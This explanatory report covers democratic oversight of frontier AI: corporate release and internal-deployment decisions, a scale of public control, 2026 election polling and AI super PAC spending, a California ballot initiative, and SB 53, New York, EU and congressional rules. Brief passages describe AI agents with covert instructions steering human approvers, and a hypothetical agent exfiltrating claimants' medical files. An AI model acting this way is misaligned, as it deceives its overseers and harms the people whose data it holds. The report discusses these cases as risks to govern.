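# Democratic oversight of advanced AI: release, adoption and security

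## Who decides about advanced AI, and what makes a decision democratic

Private companies make most of the early decisions about how advanced AI reaches the public. They build *frontier models*, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Laws often identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. That computation costs so much that only a small number of companies, the developers, do this work. Governments, employers and other organisations then choose where to use the models. Democratic oversight consists of the ways in which voters, legislatures, courts, public agencies and panels of citizens can shape all these decisions. This oversight is still limited. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on global AI governance, private firms decide many of the most important questions: what to build, how quickly,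 with what safeguards and when to release it.

### One model, five decisions

Suppose a developer plans a frontier model called Alder. The developer must first decide whether to train it, which commits a great deal of money and computing time. Senior staff make such go/no-go decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report for the safety organisation Apollo Research, lists chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees among those who make them.

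Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under this policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" judge whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether its development and release plans can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the directors. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to dangers that other companies' models already create. Nobody outside the company has a vote, even though the people whose writing goes into the training data have an interest in the outcome, as does anyone whom a dangerous capability could later harm.

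Once Alder works, its developer can use it internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines *internal deployment* as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The same managers make this decision, and outsiders may never hear of it. The internal version can also be riskier than the one customers eventually see, because developers often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let them read private code or launch training runs. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and with medicines, whose makers must submit trial plans before testing begins. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* said that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". Laws in California and New York have since begun to require some reporting on it. Anthropic promises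 to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed, so the public can learn of a decision to use such a model after the company has made it.

Internal use affects outsiders because it shapes later models. AI *agents*, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little human direction, now do much of the work of building new models. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while people supervised and approved. People still make the go/no-go decisions, but their approval may be a weak check. In one trial, where AI agents had covert instructions to favour a particular option, participants chose that option 86% of the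 time.

The third decision is *release*, which makes Alder available to people outside the developer. The company makes this decision too. The American government has examined frontier models before release, but *Architecture Without an Architect?* describes this scrutiny as voluntary and its benchmarking as classified. Release affects customers and people who never use the product, such as the victim of a fraud that Alder helped to write. The developer can cut off access that it sells over the internet, but if it publishes the *model weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy and run them, and the developer cannot take them back.

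A state benefits office now considers using Alder to sort disability claims. *Adoption* is an organisation's decision to use an AI system in its work. Here, officials make that decision and spend money approved by a legislature. Claimants cannot take their claims to a rival office. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, expect most decisions involving frontier AI to be made in institutions such as ministries, hospitals, banks and insurers. They want each institution to record who acted on the model's output, who could have overruled it and what followed. Some organisations have AI systems in use without having decided to adopt them. In a 2026 survey for a vendor of control tools, 82% of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved, though Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the survey as rough evidence.

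The office must also consider *system-level security*, which means protecting the whole system around the model: stored weights, computers, staff, permissions, monitoring and connected services. Suppose an agent running on Alder copies claimants' medical files to an outside server. Better training might have made the model less likely to try this, but narrower permissions would have kept the files out of its reach whatever it tried.

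After the leak, somebody has to decide whether to withdraw Alder. The office can stop its own use, and the developer can shut off access for everyone. Two bills before the US House of Representatives would add emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act would give them to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give them to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that, for most developers, an outsider can currently ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Withdrawal can also harm claimants, who wait longer for their money if the office has dismissed the staff who used to read the files.

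### The parts of democratic control

Democratic control over any of these decisions has several parts, and a decision can have one without the others. The first is *authorisation*, which means that the public gave the people deciding their power to do so, through an election, a statute or a mandate under a statute. Being open about a decision does not replace authorisation. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values and conduct the company wants from Claude. Anthropic explains its intentions there at length, but no public body authorised it to settle them.

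*Participation* means that the people affected can take part. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) distinguishes two forms. Participatory democracy gathers input from many people through votes, surveys and public comments. Deliberative democracy brings a smaller group together with experts to examine an issue in depth through long, structured discussion.

Those who decide must also give *public reasons*, grounds that others can inspect and dispute. Anthropic has committed to some of this. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks, and it acknowledges each redaction. But the reports bind the company to very little. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research institute, points out that they allow Anthropic to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably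 high and still proceed.

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish *accountability* from answerability, the duty to explain oneself. A manager who signs the release of Alder and later has to justify it in public is answerable, but is accountable only if somebody can respond to a bad justification with a correction, a remedy or a sanction.

The last power is the *power to reverse* a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues say control exists when identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action in time to change the outcome, and when those people must answer for failing to act. Some actions, such as publishing a model's weights, can't be undone, so control has to come before them.

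These parts help distinguish consultation from power. In 2019 France convened a panel of 150 people, chosen by lot, to propose climate measures, and the president promised to pass on its proposals "without a filter". The panel made 149 proposals. Ter-Minassian recounts that most never took effect in their original form and that the law of 2021 weakened several of the main ones. The members participated extensively, but the government and parliament kept the decision. This loss is milder than it would be inside a company, because voters can punish an elected parliament at the next election for overruling a panel, whereas a developer that sets aside the advice it asked for answers to its owners and customers.

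### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, turn this distinction into a scale that measures how much power over a decision has moved from a "unilateral authority", a body that needs nobody's approval, to a democratic process. They call a process democratic if it has "a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage". They modelled the scale on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, where control also passes in steps from one driver to another. Their running example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people.

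At Level 0 the company writes the rules alone. At Level 1 it asks for advice by convening a democratic process when it wishes. It chooses the question and turns the recommendations into rules as it sees fit. At Level 2 the process produces finished rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them through a procedure or criteria it set beforehand. At Level 3 the company loses its veto and can decline a rule only if it is found infeasible under a procedure agreed in advance, for example because it would break the law.

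At Level 3, a company can still avoid an unwelcome answer by never asking the question. Level 4 prevents this by having the company commit in advance to a trigger, such as a plan to deploy a new model, that starts a binding process even if the timing doesn't suit the company. At Level 5, the public side also governs the process itself. Several bodies that check one another decide when to hold a process, how to run it and how to change the procedure later. Ovadya and colleagues compare this to a constitutional order limited to a stated area of decisions.

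One company can sit at different levels for different decisions. The table places one decision at each.

| Level | A decision about AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0: unilateral | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a release | Current practice |
| 1: informs | A roughly representative group of Americans proposes principles for a model; Anthropic edits them and trains a research model on the result | Took place in 2023 |
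| 2: specifies | A public panel writes the safety conditions for Alder's release, which apply unless the developer vetoes them on published grounds | Hypothetical |
| 3: binds | A panel writes Alder's principles, and the developer has bound itself to use them for two years | Hypothetical |
| 4: initiates | Any plan to deploy a successor to Alder starts a binding public process on its persuasion rules | Hypothetical |
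| 5: governs itself | Public bodies decide which choices about Alder go to such a process, and revise the procedure | Hypothetical |

A high level does not by itself make a decision democratic. The closest existing example of the upper levels is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether individual social media posts should stay up. Ovadya and colleagues put those regular, binding rulings at Level 4. The board's wider policy opinions are only advisory, which puts them at Level 1. Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Its Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they only inform Meta's policies.

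For this reason the framework adds thirteen dimensions of quality, in three groups. Six concern the process. Those who decide should resemble the population (*representation*), have the facts they need (*informedness*), and weigh them carefully (*deliberation*). The result should be specific enough to act on (*substantiveness*), a determined group should not be able to manipulate the process (*robustness*), and outsiders should be able to follow and check what happened (*legibility*). Three concern the body that hands over power, which should build the process into its operations (*integration*), be able to bind itself through law or technology (*ability to bind*), and promise to comply (*commitment*). The last four concern the surrounding public. People should know about the process (*awareness*) and be willing to join it (*participation*), watchdogs should make the authority keep its promises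 (*accountability*), and the public and powerful interests should accept the process and its result (*buy-in*).

A weak process at a high level is dangerous because it can bind a company to a bad decision. However, the framework sets no minimum standard, so someone still has to judge whether a given panel is good enough for Level 3. At the lower levels, the company whose power is at stake may be the one making that judgment.

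Ovadya and colleagues also leave open which decisions deserve which level. They think the moral case for giving up power is strongest when a decision affects third parties, for better or worse, those people cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense. The benefits office's choice of Alder meets all three conditions. The developer's internal use of Alder quite possibly does too, and the public is least able to see that decision.

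### The case for a public say, and the doubts

The main argument for democratic control is that people who bear a risk should have a say in whether to take it. Ter-Minassian observes that AI now affects health care, employment and justice, so nearly everyone has a stake, but technology companies and policymakers still make the decisions. Political theorists add that democratic procedures make the use of power legitimate, guard against domination, and bring in knowledge that a small group lacks.

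If the argument holds, it applies to the design of AI systems as well as their use. Ojanen, Björk and colleagues (2026), in *Framework for Democratic AI Governance*, warn that safeguards only at the point of use would leave the politically important choices about design and data to private companies. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) likewise calls for collective input into a system's objectives, infrastructure and training data. Developers have their own reason to want outside rules, because a company that pauses alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. Anthropic concludes that third parties should probably judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers.

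The oldest doubt is whether the public has enough expertise to decide. Ter-Minassian sets out the view, taken from the French philosopher of science Étienne Klein, that evidence and method, not votes, establish scientific truth. Ovadya and colleagues agree that lay people should not make technical judgements, but they hold that many decisions about AI depend on values. Biologists should judge whether Alder could help someone make a pathogen, but they should not decide alone how much of that danger to accept in return for new medicines.

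Speed is a harder problem, because models change faster than legislatures deliberate and some decisions cannot wait for a panel to meet. Ovadya and colleagues concede that emergencies count in favour of a lower level, though a Level 4 process can set in advance how to respond to urgent cases that recur.

Secrecy is another problem, because the evidence that a public body would need may include trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Pistillo and colleagues report that redactions removed most of the decisive evidence from the most extensive independent assessment so far of AI's part in a developer's research. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let governments classify the contents of a decision record but never its existence. Citizens would then know who made a decision but be unable to judge whether it was right.

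Finally, majorities make mistakes. Ter-Minassian points to exaggerated threats and unrealistic optimism in the media, both of which can mislead voters. A well-informed majority can also be unfair. Most citizens might approve Alder for the benefits office because it saves them money, even though its errors fall on disabled claimants, who are too few to win the vote. Those claimants would need rights that a court can enforce. The Democracy Levels do not measure that protection, because they track only how far power has moved.

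## Elections, ballot measures and public opinion

Voters can formally affect decisions about AI by electing the legislators, governors and presidents who make the rules or, where the law allows, by voting on a rule directly. Opinion polls aren't binding, but politicians use them to guess what voters will reward or punish. Each of these methods captures only part of what people think. A poll offers a few set answers, and a single vote for a candidate has to cover AI, taxes and every other issue.

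### What a poll can tell a legislator

In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults whether "things in this country" were heading in the right or the wrong direction. Half were given the answers in reverse order to offset any tendency to pick the first option. Of those asked, 73% said the wrong direction, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 percentage points (6.6 points among the 405 people who leaned towards neither party). The question measures the national mood well, but legislators can't use it to work out what to change.

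Poll questions about AI are narrower but still leave a lot open. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a CNN poll from the same month in which more than 75% of people had fears and concerns about the growth of AI. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 71% of Ohioans polled by Bowling Green State University in October favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. The question named a policy, but the result does not show how long respondents thought the ban should last, how large a building it should cover, or how many of the 71% would give up the jobs and property tax revenue that data centres can bring.

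A large majority for "regulating AI" would not show which regulations people want. At a *Newsweek* event after the election, Nick Penniman, who founded the political reform group Issue One, called for product-liability rules and a federal agency to evaluate AI systems before deployment. Leading the Future, a political network funded by technology investors, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Someone who tells a pollster that the government should regulate AI could be agreeing with either. The choice matters because different policies impose different burdens. Liability costs a developer money only after a court finds it responsible for harm, testing before release takes the developer time, and a new agency costs taxpayers money unless the companies pay for it.

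### From opinion to candidates

Dislike of data centres crosses party lines. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that large majorities of voters opposed building one in their community, as did most self-described Republicans. Members of Congress are much more divided by party. *Newsweek* scored their records on AI from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), and Rouhandeh reports average scores on data centres of 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. A Republican who dislikes data centres but prefers the party on most other issues cannot express both views with one vote. Most Republicans in the CBS exit polls still voted for Republican candidates.

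Several Democrats campaigned on data centres in the November 2026 midterm elections. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and won the seat. In South Carolina's Senate race, Annie Andrews called the Republican Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Democrats also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans on platforms that included hard-line positions on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

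These campaigns were about buildings, and the complaints were mostly about electricity bills, water and noise. A vote for Brown based on those complaints does not show who the voter thinks should approve the release of a frontier model.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Early on 4 November, Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) put them at 220 House seats and 53 Senate seats, including two independents, with some races still uncalled. Their majorities control committees and can call hearings. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and President Trump can veto any that pass. Members who promised to act on AI must also agree on which of the bills before Congress to support.

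### The money

Two networks of *super PACs* fought over AI in these elections. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, puts the networks' total spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. One network, Leading the Future, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The other, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition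 that none of the money be spent on elections.

The table uses Sataua's figures for the largest contest and some of the closer ones.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), jointly with a pro-data-centre committee | None listed | Annie Andrews (D) won, 51.1% to 46.7% |
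| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Florida 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,426 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Flint conceded to Sam Forstag (D) |

Bores, who lost the New York primary, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier developers. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The result was not a verdict on AI regulation, because voters had no choice between a candidate for AI rules and one against them.

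After June the networks became cautious. Sledge found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries, and that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Backing candidates in safe seats makes a committee's win rate a poor measure of its influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that served as a model for the AI networks. Fairshake claimed winners in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

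The money may still have affected policy despite the losses. A state legislator who saw a network spend $8.1 million against Bores may hesitate to write a similar law, and election results would not show that.

### Did AI move votes?

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. The advocacy group Climate Power publicised a Hart Research exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). Such an advantage is weak evidence that the issue won votes, because people tend to trust the party they already support.

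Other polls seem to contradict each other. In the CBS exit polls, over half of voters called data centres a major factor. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) also reports that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

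Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the questions. A voter can have several major factors but only one that matters most, and few people would put AI first. In an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about 4 in 10 named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

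None of these surveys shows how many people would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue. CBS found that most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but those voters include lifelong Democrats as well as people who switched. To separate them, a researcher would have to follow the same voters through the campaign, or compare similar districts where only some candidates raised the subject. The polls so far support the claim that Americans widely dislike data centres, but they are much weaker evidence that this dislike decided races.

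Politicians may have responded to public resistance to data centres. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser quoted by Mills, noted that the governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Mamo took their shifts as a sign of this resistance but admitted he had not seen their private polling.

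### Forty-one local votes

On the day of the midterms, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped construction. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other developments. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between the Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions.

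In Ohio, voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while those in Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centres. Some of the ballot questions in Illinois were only advisory.

The score of 40 to 1 does not measure national opinion, since a town is more likely to hold such a vote if its residents already object to a project. Mamo warned against treating the results as a national mandate, because some places want the investment. Residents also gained only a narrow power. If Piqua bans data centres, the developer of Alder, the imaginary frontier model from the previous section, can train it elsewhere, and Piqua's residents still have no say in its release.

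### A proposed AI commission for California

A statewide measure can reach further, and California lets citizens propose a law and put it to a vote if they collect enough signatures. Oldham (2026) submitted the amended text of one such initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (25-0034A1), on 5 January 2026. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which estimates the costs of such measures, reviewed it on 20 January. Both documents predate signature gathering, so they don't show whether the initiative qualified for the November ballot.

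The initiative would cover a company that meets three conditions. It must have its main research site in California or employ at least 100 people there on frontier AI. It must meet two of six measures of scale, which include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, and a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations. It must also develop or control a system above a capability threshold. A new California AI Safety Commission would set that threshold, but a temporary one would apply first. Alder would cross the temporary threshold if its training used more than 10^26 operations, it passed three of five professional examinations (in law or medicine, for example), or it could work on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human help.

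The commission would have seven members. The governor would appoint three, subject to state senate confirmation. The attorney general would appoint two, and the leadership of each legislative chamber would appoint one. Members would serve six-year terms and could be removed only for cause. Nobody could join within three years of holding a senior job at a covered company, or take a job at one for five years after leaving the commission.

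Each company would have to publish a plan to deal with five kinds of harm: lost jobs, safety risks, loss of human control, damage to democracy and concentration of power. The commission would certify companies whose plans match the best practices that at least one company has shown to be feasible. Certified companies would have to give 14 days' notice before expanding their AI's capabilities, and others 45 days. "Expansion" includes some training runs and letting a system modify itself, so the commission could learn of decisions that companies now make in private.

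The commission would have more limited power to stop companies. To delay an uncertified company, it would have to find that the company's plan is materially inadequate, that a certified rival has shown that better practice is feasible, that the gap creates a material risk, and that delay is needed to keep the company from overtaking more careful rivals. The delay could last up to 180 days, though the company could end it sooner by fixing the problem. The commission could not use these orders to hold back the whole industry, so if every developer handled a risk equally badly, it could not delay any of them on that ground. The best company's conduct would therefore set the standard, regardless of how much risk the public would accept.

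The commission could issue an emergency order immediately, without making that comparison, if it had substantial evidence that a catastrophe was close, that people were about to lose control of a system, or that someone was bypassing required safety controls. The order would expire after 14 days unless the commission held a hearing, after which it could extend the order for up to 60 days. A company that expanded in defiance of a delay or emergency order could be fined up to 20% of its California revenue for the period, and executives up to $1 million per violation. Some wilful violations would carry two to six years in prison.

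The Legislative Analyst's Office expects the scheme to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees, assessments and penalties would generally cover. A company would pay up to 0.5% of its California revenue each year, to a maximum of $20 million, so at the full rate the cap takes effect at $4 billion of revenue. The office also warns that companies might change their research or investment in California, which would affect tax revenue by an amount it could not predict.

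### The argument over direct votes

A direct vote is attractive mainly because it separates one issue from the rest. A Republican can vote to restrict data centres and still vote for Republican candidates. Citizens can also act when legislators won't, and they can vote on questions that the companies concerned would rather not ask.

A ballot measure on a single issue can still bundle several policies. Oldham's text is 28 pages long, and voters can only vote yes or no on it. A voter who wanted emergency powers over dangerous models but no duty to compensate displaced workers would have to accept or reject both. Voters also don't have to study the text before voting, whereas a deliberative poll asks people for their views after they have heard evidence and discussed it.

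Critics also worry about campaign money. According to Sataua's figures, the two AI networks spent about $23 million on a single House primary, and they could spend far more on a measure that allowed fines of 20% of revenue. Leading the Future's spending won few close races in 2026, but this is only partly reassuring, because voters usually know a candidate's party and may learn about a technical measure mostly from advertising.

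Fixed definitions go out of date quickly in this field. Until the commission wrote its own definition, one trigger for review under the initiative would be an improvement of 20% on any of four named tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics, or on successors that the commission designated. A model that already scores 90% on a test cannot improve by 20%, so that trigger would miss further gains on that test. To address this, the initiative includes other triggers, such as computing power, and requires the commission to review its definitions at least once a year. This flexibility leaves more decisions to the commission and fewer to voters, who would be approving a body whose most important rules did not yet exist.

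Mistakes in the law itself would be harder to fix. The legislature could strengthen it by a two-thirds vote of each house, but any amendment that narrowed its coverage, weakened enforcement or reduced the commission's authority would need another statewide vote. Supporters can reply that the requirement protects the law from lobbying by the companies it regulates, but it would also prevent the legislature from relaxing a badly drafted rule on its own.

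## Laws that place duties on AI developers

Legislatures make most of the binding rules on frontier developers, and they can fix a badly drafted law more easily than voters can fix a ballot measure. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union has a stricter law, and members of Congress are working on two competing proposals. The effect of any such law depends on which companies it covers, what they must do and publish, who enforces it and what the penalties are.

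### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

The law covers every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

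The duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Many serious harms fall outside this definition. If Alder helped criminals commit a million separate frauds of $2,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but probably not in a single incident.

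SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a capability is dangerous, what it then does about that capability, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights and how it manages risks from internal use. The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten.

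Suppose Alder's developer promises in its framework that two outside teams will test the model's biological safeguards before release. SB 53 does not require this promise, but the company breaks the law if it releases Alder after only one team has done the testing. It can avoid the violation by changing the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies therefore take on more legal risk when they promise more.

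Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model when it releases it, such as the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and details that affect security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as protecting that information allows.

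The rules on internal use give the public much less information. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The California Legislature exempted these summaries from the public records law, so only a few state officials can use them to learn about a model before its release.

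Under SB 53, only California's attorney general, an elected official, can sue for a penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must publish a report but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't. SB 53 gives nobody the power to delay or forbid a release. It provides some parts of democratic control, namely public reasons and some accountability, but no power to reverse a decision.

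### A worked example of coverage

Whether a law covers Alder depends first on how much computation went into it. The usual estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the model then takes about four more per parameter.

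If Alder has 1 trillion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That is 20% above California's threshold and twelve times the main European threshold of 10^25.

Small changes in design or training can move a model across a legal threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, Alder would need 9 × 10^25 operations, just below California's threshold. If the developer then spent another 2 × 10^25 on fine-tuning, SB 53 would apply, because it counts later modifications as well as the original training run, and the total would be 1.1 × 10^26. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token. If Alder used 100 billion of its trillion parameters at a time, training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, about an eighth of California's threshold but still just above Europe's.

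The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Training methods improve, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. The preamble to the EU's law counts the computation used to produce such training data, but SB 53 does not mention it. A finished model can also perform better with more time for each problem or better software tools, neither of which adds to the computation counted for its training.

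Legislators still use training computation to define which models a law covers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can enact them.

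The revenue test also leaves a gap. Suppose a laboratory raises $3 billion, trains a model larger than Alder and uses it only for its own research. Because it has no sales, it is not a large developer under SB 53, so it needs no framework and does not have to send the state summaries of internal risk. The public has almost no other way to find out about such a laboratory.

### New York and the European Union

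New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act closely resembles SB 53. It uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The main difference is that New York is creating an office to oversee these companies within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

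The EU AI Act covers a much wider group of companies. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Some of these duties do not apply to providers that release a model openly. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

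The Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, taking account of its abilities and number of users, which partly makes up for the weaknesses of a fixed threshold. Providers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The duty to reduce risk is the important difference from SB 53, which requires a company to describe its approach and then follow it.

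The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and require providers to reduce risks. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can challenge fines before the EU's Court of Justice.

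### The two proposals in Congress

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House as H.R. 9925. The July text, which Trahan has since proposed to revise, would place more duties on larger developers. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model. A developer would count as "large" if over the past 36 months it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and as "very large" if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

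Because the bill counts spending, it treats as large some companies that California's SB 53 treats as small. A developer that earns $40 million a year and spent $2 billion over three years would be large under the bill but not under SB 53. A laboratory with no sales would still not have the duties of a large developer, because the bill requires both revenue and spending.

Large developers would have to register, publish a framework and follow it, hire a third party to audit their compliance each year, and report regularly on the risks of internal use. Unlike California, the federal government would set minimum requirements for the framework. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write them within 180 days.

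Very large developers would also need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This requirement goes much further than disclosure, but it leaves a private organisation to make the difficult value judgement of how to weigh the benefits against the risk.

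Violating the reporting and framework duties would cost a developer up to $1 million a day. The federal attorney general, or a state attorney general who opted in, could bring the case. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency.

The Under Secretary could raise the computation threshold but not lower it, which could become a serious weakness. The power to raise it would help if 10^26 operations became routine for harmless models, but if better methods made smaller models dangerous, only Congress could lower the threshold. The sponsors' text also needs correcting, because it prints the threshold as "10✖26", or 260 operations, instead of 10^26.

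The bill has sponsors from both parties but had made little progress by early September. The legislation tracker LegiScan listed only its introduction and its referral to two committees on 23 July (*US HB9925*, 2026). One cosponsor, the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, had wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September and to add language on containing models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

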